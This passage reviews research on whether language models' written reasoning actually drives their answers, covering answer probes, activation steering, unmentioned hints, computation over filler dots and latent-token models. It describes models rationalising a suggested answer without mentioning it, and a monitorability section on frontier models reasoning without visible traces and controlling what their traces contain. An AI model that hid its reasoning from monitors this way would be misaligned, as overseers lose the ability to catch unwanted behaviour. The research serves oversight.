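The paper also proposes a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage. Ye and colleagues place it 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and suggest that models could skip the steps after it. In their results it ranges from 63% to 100%, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall within the stated range. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last of 16 steps, so there are no later steps to skip.

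## Answers settled before the trace begins

If a trace has little effect on the answer, the model may have settled on that answer before it wrote anything, which is called pre-commitment. Ye and colleagues inferred this for Gemma from its response to corrupted text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the early answer inside the model. They tested three hypotheses:

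1. A probe can read the final answer from the model's activations before the trace.
2. Pushing activations in the direction the probe has found changes the answer.
3. A model pushed towards a wrong answer writes false premises, or conclusions that don't follow from true ones.

The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each of the four tasks had two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement fits a description of how objects are ordered, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Every prompt contained four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

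### Reading the answer at the last token of the prompt

The researchers saved the hidden states at that final colon for 500 training questions per task. They then let the model write its trace and grouped the states by the answer it eventually gave. At each layer, the probe is the difference between the two group averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question gets a high score if its state points in a similar direction to $w$. The table shows how well the best layer predicted the final answer. Each figure is the probability that a question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than one it answers "no", so 0.5 is chance.

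| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probe probably predicts the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. With a trace, Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a probe that detected only the correct answer would score between about 0.67 and 0.80, depending on how the mistakes were split between "yes" and "no". The actual score is 0.988, which is too high for such a probe unless many of the errors were unreadable responses.

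The probes can't be predicting the letter of the answer, because the researchers shuffled which option was A and which was B. When they passed the probe directions through the models' output layers, the top words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They conclude that the probes find general concepts that determine the answer rather than a dedicated signal for "my answer is A".

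### Pushing activations towards the wrong answer

To test whether the direction matters, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the other answer. At the probe's best layer, they changed the hidden state of every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

They varied the strength $\alpha$ from $-20$ to $20$ in steps of 2. As a control, they pushed equally far in random directions orthogonal to $w$.

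The probe direction changed more answers than the random ones in every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where random pushes changed fewer answers. But the rate for random directions generally levelled off at about 50%, as it would if the model were guessing between two answers. A 50% flip rate is therefore not evidence that a direction is meaningful if random pushes of the same strength change as many answers. Strong pushes also left many responses without a readable answer, which ended most of the tests before $\alpha$ reached 20.

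The probe reads the state at the colon, but the push starts at the next token, so the early state never changes. The result therefore shows that the direction matters while the model writes its trace and answer, but not that the answer encoded at the colon has any effect. Patching the colon with the state from a question with the opposite answer would test this more directly. If the answer flipped, the early state would have to be the cause. An unchanged answer would be only weak evidence against an effect, because later tokens can still attend to the original question.

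The push also continues at the tokens where the model gives its answer, so it may simply raise the score of one option there. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ending the push before the answer phrase. They claim that the direction is causal, relevant to the answer and available before the trace, but leave open whether the push changes an answer the model has already settled on.

### The reasoning behind the flipped answers

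Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the traces that now led to a wrong answer. It checked whether they contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. A random sample of 200 judgements broke down like this:

| Premises | Conclusion | Name in the paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false | Follows | Confabulation | 23.5% |
| All true | Doesn't follow | Non-entailment | 20% |
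| At least one false | Doesn't follow | Hallucination | 54% |
| All true | Follows | Sound reasoning | 2.5% |

The sample mixes models, tasks and push strengths, and hallucination became more common as the push grew stronger. The responses in the last row must have been misjudged, since sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini judged the same 200 responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

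In one confabulation, a model pushed towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In one case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Cox and colleagues use both faults to defend the claim that the direction is causal. They argue that if the push merely damaged the model's reasoning, the model would be unlikely to pick a falsehood that fits the wrong conclusion. They also argue that if the push changed the answer by changing the content of the trace, the trace should support the new answer, but in non-entailment it still supports the old one.

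The reply about damage is convincing for some of the confabulations, but more than half of the sample is hallucination, which general damage would produce. A confabulating model also may not have chosen its answer first. Pushing it towards "plausible" may make it accept that Messi plays basketball and then reason correctly from that mistake, in which case the answer depends on the trace. A push at the answer tokens would produce non-entailment even if no answer existed before the trace.

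### Two routes to one answer

Even if the early answer influences the final one, the trace could also matter. The model can have two routes to the same answer, just as it can get an intermediate value from either the question or its own writing.

The same paper contains evidence of this. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the trace with either "..." or a GPT-5 rewrite that implied the opposite answer without stating it. Replacing the trace with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. On anachronisms, where the probes could decode the early answer almost perfectly, the wrong trace still changed 52% to 78% of answers. So these models rarely need the trace on anachronisms, but they often follow it when it implies the opposite answer.

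In an ordinary run, both routes lead to the same answer, and only an intervention on each can separate them. Whether a probe can read the answer early and whether the model uses the trace are independent questions, and there is an example of every combination:

| | Trace used | Trace barely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer readable early** | Anachronisms, Qwen2.5-7B: probe score 1.000, and a wrong trace changes 78% of answers | Social acceptability, Qwen2.5-7B: probe score 0.998, and a wrong trace changes 14% |
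| **Answer hard to read early** | Chained equations, Qwen2.5-7B: probes read the final value 17.9% of the time, and patching a written equation changes the next step | Logical deduction, Qwen2.5-1.5B: probe score 0.707, and a wrong trace changes 18% |

In the logical deduction example, removing the trace changed none of the 50 answers, yet the probe could hardly predict the answers before the trace began. The model may compute its answer from the question only when it reaches the answer slot, without using the trace.

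Cox and colleagues describe removing the trace as the direct test of whether the answer forms before it. Removal can show that the model doesn't need the trace, but not when the model computes the answer. The prompt still contained four examples with written reasoning, which may have helped the model answer without writing its own.

### Where the probes fail

Arithmetic is the main counterexample to widespread pre-commitment, because probes on the chained equations detected little sign of the final value before the trace. Cox and colleagues' probes are also weaker on logical deduction, where they score 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning helps most on that task, so pre-commitment seems to occur mainly where a model can answer without a trace.

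That pattern holds between tasks but not within logical deduction:

| Model | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Gemma 2 9B gains the most from its trace, yet its answers are the easiest to predict before the trace begins. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing, and its answers are the hardest to predict. One possible reason is that the researchers sampled the responses with some randomness. A model that is right only 62% of the time on a two-way choice may give different answers on different attempts, and no probe could predict those reliably. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model works out its answer in the trace. Sampling several responses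 to each question would show how predictable the answers are.

The researchers also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its probe scores were considerably lower except on anachronisms, where they exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions, even on anachronisms. The researchers speculate that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the trace. The failure could also mean that this way of steering doesn't suit the model. They expect reasoning models to commit early too when the models are confident, because working everything out again would waste computation.

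### Hints that the trace never mentions

An experiment with hints comes closer to separating the two routes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. When the hint made one of their three small models switch to the suggested answer, the trace omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. Other researchers have treated such omissions as a sign that the trace is a rationalisation.

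To test this, they combined questions and traces from different runs. Let $x$ be the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for them, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects of the hint are:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

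Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the trace written under its influence. If adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If removing the hint but keeping the trace written under its influence gives 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. If the probability is 80% with both, the total increase is 70 points, which exceeds the 50-point sum of the two effects because the hint and the trace reinforce each other.

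With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three question sets. So a trace that doesn't mention a hint can still pass on the hint's influence. In Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the question sets, while in Gemma 3 4B the direct effect was larger on two.

Which route dominated also depended on the type of hint. The direct route generally dominated when metadata in the prompt revealed the answer, while the indirect route dominated when black squares marked the suggested option and the correct options in the solved examples. In Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the traces written under its influence made the hinted answer less likely.

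The method for finding silent traces is a weak point. The researchers used a language model as a judge, and it detected only 31% of actual mentions of the hint, while only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. These figures and the judge's 80% agreement with human labels imply that about one in eight of the traces it labeled silent did mention the hint. The researchers checked two of their other tests on traces with none of the hint's wording, and the results of both tests held.

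A trace may also state an answer before the model gives its final one. Part of the indirect effect could then come from the model copying that answer rather than from the reasoning before it. Cutting the trace before any stated answer would rule this out.

An indirect effect also doesn't rule out pre-commitment. The model could settle on B as soon as it reads the hint, write a trace that supports B, and then use that trace when it answers. The trace would then be both a rationalisation and a cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava therefore show that these traces affect the answer, but not that the model reached its conclusion by writing them.

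### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how internal features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a user suggested an answer to a mathematics problem, and the model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it.

Suppose the suggested answer is 4 and the last step is to multiply by 5. A model that works backwards from 4 writes 0.8 as the intermediate value because 5×0.8=4, but the reader sees a normal calculation from 0.8 to 4.

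Such a trace could still pass a patching test. If researchers replaced the state at 0.8 with one for 0.6, the model might well answer 3, which would count as a predicted flip. The flip would show that the last step uses the written value, but not where that value came from. To find that out, researchers would have to change the suggested answer and see whether the intermediate value changes with it.

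The circuit study shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often. A user's suggestion also differs from the early answers in Cox and colleagues' experiments because it is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to compute it.

### Features shared by direct and written answers

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal features behind direct answers with those behind answers that follow a trace. The researchers ran five models on mathematics, logic and science questions, once with a trace and once without. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at the answer position into features and identified those active in both runs.

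They then removed these shared features from the direct-answer run, which greatly lowered the answer's probability. Removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B on logic questions, the shared features accounted for 96% of the drop from removing all active features. Removing them from the run with a trace had a similar effect, so largely the same features drive both kinds of answer.

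This fits the idea that a model can reach the same answer by two routes, but it is weak evidence about which route the model takes. The researchers tested only questions on which the direct and written answers agree, and they compared states just before the model gives that answer. By then, the states could look the same whether the model read the result from the trace or computed it directly from the question.

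The researchers treat a large drop in probability as evidence of a faithful trace, but a model that ignored its trace completely would also score high for faithfulness. Its states at the answer position would be almost identical in the two runs, so nearly all active features would be shared, and removing them would lower the probability about as much as possible. To detect this, the test would need a further step, such as changing the trace and checking whether the shared features change with it.

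### Harder problems without written working

Most of these experiments used small models on fairly easy questions. Larger models can now solve much harder problems without writing out intermediate steps, so they have more opportunities to settle on an answer before the trace begins.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its tests of frontier models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how hard the problems are for people, so they don't show how many consecutive steps a model carries out internally.

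AISI's concern is monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. Monitors often read a model's trace, and they lose information if the model no longer has to write its reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

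In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues found that models get better at reasoning without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

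AISI measured what GPT-6 Astra can do without written working. Pre-commitment concerns what the model does when it can write, so none of this shows that it ignores a trace when it writes one. On anachronisms, much smaller models could also answer without a trace, but a wrong trace still changed most of their answers. To test for pre-commitment in frontier models, researchers would need to alter the traces for problems that a model can solve with or without a trace, and compare the results with those for problems it can solve only with one.

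## Filler and latent tokens: intermediate values that are never written

Most of the patches so far replaced the hidden state behind a number or word the model had written, so a reader of the trace could see which value was being changed. But a hidden state can also hold information that its token doesn't show. The cleanest way to test whether a model uses this information is to keep the text identical and change only the hidden states.

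### The same summary with a different cache

In *MEMENTO*, Qwen3-8B reasons in blocks and writes a short summary after each one. The software then deletes the block from the key-value cache, so the model continues with only the question, the summaries and the current block. But the model computed each summary's keys and values while it could still attend to the block, so they may contain information missing from the summary's text.

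To test this, the researchers discarded the cache whenever the model finished a summary and recomputed it from the question and the summaries alone. The words of the summary stayed the same, but their hidden states were now computed without access to the block. This change caused the 15-point drop in accuracy on the mathematics competition. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the accuracy after recomputing has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

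The researchers first trained the model to write blocks and summaries with everything in view, and then to work with the finished blocks hidden. In both stages, the states behind each summary drew on its block. Because the model never trained with recomputed states, some of the 15 points may come from unfamiliarity rather than lost information. A model trained on recomputed states might also learn to write fuller summaries. The result shows that this model relies on more than the words of its summaries, but an ordinary model can still look back at its full reasoning, so it has less need to store that reasoning in the states behind a summary.

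A second experiment shows that such content easily gets into the cache. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real trace and trained a small network to read the digits from the keys and values of the summaries. That block's summary was unrelated to the passcode, yet the network identified 65% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 71% in Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% by guessing. It still identified 27% and 23% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone. Its accuracy on the summary before the block was exactly at chance.

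The passcode was useless for the problem, so the model apparently passes on information whether or not the problem requires it. Only the drop in accuracy after recomputing the cache shows that the model uses some of what the cache holds.

### Computing over dots

If the hidden states of a summary can hold content that the summary doesn't state, the hidden states of meaningless tokens might hold unwritten content too. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Dots* by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 2 3 4 5, between the question and the answer. They told two large models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to answer immediately without any reasoning.

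| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec=50, cad=2bec−21; what is 2cad−29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

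The real systems of equations also contain variables that the answer doesn't depend on. Kimi K2 got an easier version with smaller constants, so the last row isn't a comparison of the two models.

The kind of filler made little difference as long as it was regular. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally with one-fact addition, while scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse. Filler before the question didn't help, so a longer prompt is not enough by itself. That result is expected if the model uses the filler to work on the question, because tokens that come before the question can't attend to it.

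Models can also benefit from filler they write themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote its own in 71% of attempts when instructed and shown how. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. But filler doesn't always help. Qwen 3 480B gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

Filler can't help in quite the same way as written steps, because a dot doesn't feed an intermediate result back into the first layer. A dot's state at one layer can depend only on lower layers at the same and earlier positions, so the number of layers limits the longest chain of consecutive operations between question and answer, however many dots there are. The dots do let the model run several computations in parallel and store their results.

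### Where the values appear

Brauer and colleagues first looked at where the models attend. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, it gave 3% or 4% to the question, and 13% to the filler with 10 dots or 18% with 100. The dots attended to the question and to each other. Most of the remaining attention went to the instructions and the solved examples in the prompt.

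They then applied the logit lens at every dot and every layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers with 10 dots, the first number appeared mainly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before correct answers. It was missing when the answer was wrong, although the two numbers were still there.

The researchers conclude that in the wrong cases the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The presence of both numbers supports this. The absence of the correct sum adds little support, because the logit lens comes close to reading the answer itself in the last layers just before the answer, and a model about to answer wrongly would be unlikely to show the correct sum there.

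For systems of equations, they compared runs with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning. In the example from the table, the values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129:

| Condition | Where the logit lens finds the values |
|---|---|
| No filler | All at the answer position, the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones |
| 25 dots | Spread across the dots, in the same order from lower to higher layers |
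| Written reasoning | Each value just before the token where the model writes it |

The dots therefore seem to spread out the calculation the model would otherwise do in a single pass, rather than hold an unwritten version of the written steps. This fits the limit on consecutive operations. The pattern for written reasoning also agrees with Kudo and colleagues' probes on chained equations. But Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye, from averages over 500 problems per condition on one task, and they don't claim it proves the two procedures differ.

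They also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. For each problem, they summed the logit lens scores over all the dots and the upper half of the layers, after subtracting the average for other problems. In DeepSeek V3, the value of the middle variable (79 in the example) ranked among the top two numbers in 82% of the systems of equations the model solved.

When the task was to add two facts, the numbers were harder to recover, and both were in the top two only 35% of the time. When another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the 50 highest-scoring tokens, it named both numbers in 82% of cases. This fell to 36% when the researchers left only numbers in the list, so Claude was relying on words such as the names of the elements. Someone monitoring a model could probably recover simple calculations this way even when the text is only dots, but a plan or an intention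 might not correspond to any single token.

### Transplanting the cache behind the dots

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses these states by replacing the keys and values at the dots with those from another run. For example, the receiving run might be asked for the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76), and the source run for the atomic number of tungsten plus 62 (136). The replacement covers every layer, so none of the receiving run's original keys or values remain at the dots.

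The researchers ranked every token in the vocabulary by its score as the next token. In 500 pairs with 100 dots, the source run's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. In 13% of these pairs, it ranked first and the model gave it as its answer. In 409 pairs of systems of equations, the source run's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and it ranked first in 6.4% of pairs.

The change in rank is evidence that the model reads something specific from the dots. Damage from the transplant alone wouldn't explain why 136 in particular overtook 85 other tokens. But the source answer usually didn't become the model's answer, so the use is partial, meaning that what the model reads from the dots is only one of several influences on its answer.

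It is unclear how strong this influence is, because ranks don't measure it well. Far down the list, many tokens have similar scores, so a small increase in score can move one past dozens of others. Getting from rank 11 to rank 1 may take a much larger increase than getting from 96 to 11. The normalised logit difference between the two answers would show how far the transplant shifted the model from one answer toward the other.

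There are several possible reasons why full swaps are rare:

- The question is still in view, and DeepSeek V3 can answer more than half of the one-fact questions without any filler.
- Some source runs got their own problem wrong, so their caches may not have contained the right value. When the source run was right and the receiving run wrong, the swap rate rose to 22%.
- The researchers apparently ran both prompts to the end before exchanging the cache. If so, tokens after the dots, such as "Answer:", kept states that the receiving run had computed from its own dots, and these may already have contained the old answer.

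The first reason can't be the whole explanation. Without filler, the model does worse on systems of equations than on one-fact questions, so it should depend more on the dots there, yet swaps are rarer. The transplant changed 34.7% of the answers to systems of equations, but 28.3% changed to something other than the source run's answer, so most of the visible effect is disruption rather than predicted flips. Perhaps the model combines a new value from the dots with an old one from elsewhere and gets a result that fits neither run.

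The best evidence that the model uses particular values comes from the two-fact task, where the two numbers appear at partly different dots. Here the researchers used pairs that share one element and differ in the other, with both runs correct. They transplanted either all 53 filler positions, only those where the logit lens often found the number that differed, or only the rest:

| Number that differs | Transplanted positions | Places gained by the source answer | Full swaps |
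|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Patching the larger group of positions has hardly any effect, although its states come from the same source run. So inserting states from another run isn't enough to produce the effect, and in this case the logit lens correctly located the information that matters.

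The transplants still don't show whether the dots pass on a fact or a finished sum, because both runs add the same number to the fact. As with patches on written steps, a source run that adds a different number, as in "tungsten plus 50", would distinguish the two.

### Models that reason in vectors

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not specially trained to compute over dots. Other researchers train models to replace the written trace with hidden vectors, called latent tokens. Zhu and colleagues packed each number into a latent token using a code they designed, but the training of the models here does not specify the form of the vectors.

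In one such method, Coconut, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. CODI does the same with a fixed number of vectors, usually six. It also trains the model so that its hidden state just before the answer matches the one it would have had after writing out its steps. Because each vector re-enters at the first layer, these models can carry out more consecutive operations than a model given a row of dots.

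Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested which part of such a model passes on an intermediate value. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 5 red balls and 13 balls in total. In the source run's problem, 11 red balls remain. If the transplant from the source run makes the model use 11 instead of 5, the model should answer 11+8=19.

They used two small models based on GPT-2, one trained with CODI and the other with a related method, Sim-CoT. They replaced the cached values, but not the keys, at the latent tokens in the last third of the layers. The models then gave the predicted answer at these rates:

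| What the researchers copied | CODI-GPT2 | Sim-CoT-GPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 97.8% | 63.6% |
| Cached values and the current hidden state | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| Cached values from a random problem | 3.3% | 3.1% |

In these cases, the model's freely generated answer flipped as predicted, and the 97.8% rate is far higher than any in the experiments with dots. Patching the cache alone is enough to change the answer in CODI-GPT2, but in Sim-CoT-GPT2 it is often necessary to also patch the hidden state from which the model is about to continue.

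One control gave a puzzling result. According to the paper's appendix, its source problem ends with the same numbers of red and blue balls but reaches them by a different subtraction, such as 14−3 instead of 13−2. The answer is also 19, but transplanting the values from this problem produced 19 in only 0.6% of cases. If the cache simply held a finished 11 or 19, this source should have worked too. Ding and colleagues take such results to mean that the cached values are tied to the whole calculation. Alternatively, the source problems may differ in some way the description leaves out.

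The result doesn't generalise well even within CODI. Three newly trained models also solved the problems reliably, but replacing the values in layers 8 and 9 worked at most 14% of the time, compared with about 90% in the original model. Replacing the entire cache, including the part for the question tokens, still worked about 87% to 91% of the time. The new models therefore seem to divide the information differently between the question and the latent tokens.

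In larger models with 8 billion parameters, replacing the cache at the latent tokens never produced the predicted answer. On most tasks, replacing the cache for the question always did, even before the first latent step. This second result is unsurprising, since the replacement amounts to giving the model a different question. But together the results suggest that these models store no needed value in their latent tokens, and that a latent trace can be as dispensable as a written one.

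### Which latent steps matter

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task with a strict order. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With the inputs 4, 9 and 5, the intermediate value is 4×9+1=37, and the answer is the remainder of 37×5+1=186, which is 36.

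The logit lens found the intermediate value at all six latent tokens. To test which positions mattered, the researchers changed the second input, which corrupts the intermediate value, and restored one state at a time from the intact run. At the best layer, restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent steps always recovered the right answer. Restoring a state did so about 80% of the time at the first latent token and 70% at the second, but never at later ones, even though the value was readable there.

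The model may still use the later tokens despite the zeros, because the answer position could read the value that a patch spoiled from the earlier tokens instead. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to any of the latent tokens or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Unblocking any one of the first four latent tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. The third and fourth therefore seem to hold usable copies of the value, even though patching them had no effect.

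When the researchers changed the last input instead, restoring the latent tokens never helped, but restoring the state at the answer position did. The model seems to read this input directly from the question and combine it with the intermediate value only at the end.

On longer problems, with four or more multiplications, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values from the latent tokens. They suggest that the model can do without the early values because 50 isn't prime, so different earlier results often lead to the same later one. When they used a prime number instead, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

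Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a broader but cruder test in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, setting one of six latent vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI models and counting how often the answer changed. On GSM8K word problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, while on questions about everyday knowledge the rate mostly stayed below 10%. As with written traces, arithmetic seems to depend more on the intermediate steps than everyday knowledge does.

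These rates count any change of answer, including changes that occur because the vector is unlike anything the model normally produces. The low rates are therefore more informative than the high ones. Most answers stayed the same even after such a drastic intervention, so few of them depended on any single latent step.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly a change at one step affects the answer that can be read at each later step. In written traces, each step mainly affected the next one. In latent traces, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it often skipped from an early step to the last. The order of latent tokens therefore does not reliably show the order of a calculation.

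### Spaces and punctuation in ordinary responses

Ordinary responses also contain tokens with little meaning of their own, such as line breaks, indents and commas. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found that some of these tokens pass on the influence of a user's suggestion. They gave two models accounts of moral conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

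This sentence lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A keyword search of 500 responses per model found mentions of the suggestion in only 4 responses from Gemma and 113 from the DeepSeek model, though it may have missed some.

The researchers then fed each model the same response twice, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without. Since the response was fixed, any difference in the predicted next tokens had to come from the prompt or from the hidden states behind the response. They measured this difference as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, copied the states at selected tokens from one run to the other, and calculated how much of the difference disappeared:

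$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{after the patch}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{before the patch}}}$$

| Patched tokens | Gemma | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective single group | 11.4% (whitespace) | 11.3% (question) |
| Whitespace or punctuation, plus the question | 16.2% | 19.3% |

These figures were 2.3 to 8.1 times as high as those for an equal number of random tokens. The question came right after the suggestion in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that its tokens store some of the suggestion's influence. The result for whitespace in Gemma's response is more surprising, although it resembles the case of Harry Potter's flight, where the word "Thus" already held most of the answer.

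More than 80% of the difference remained after the largest patch, so most of the suggestion's influence reached the predictions some other way. For example, later tokens could still attend to the suggestion itself. Im and colleagues tested only one suggestion on one kind of question. Because they fixed the response, they did not measure any influence the suggestion has by changing what the model writes.
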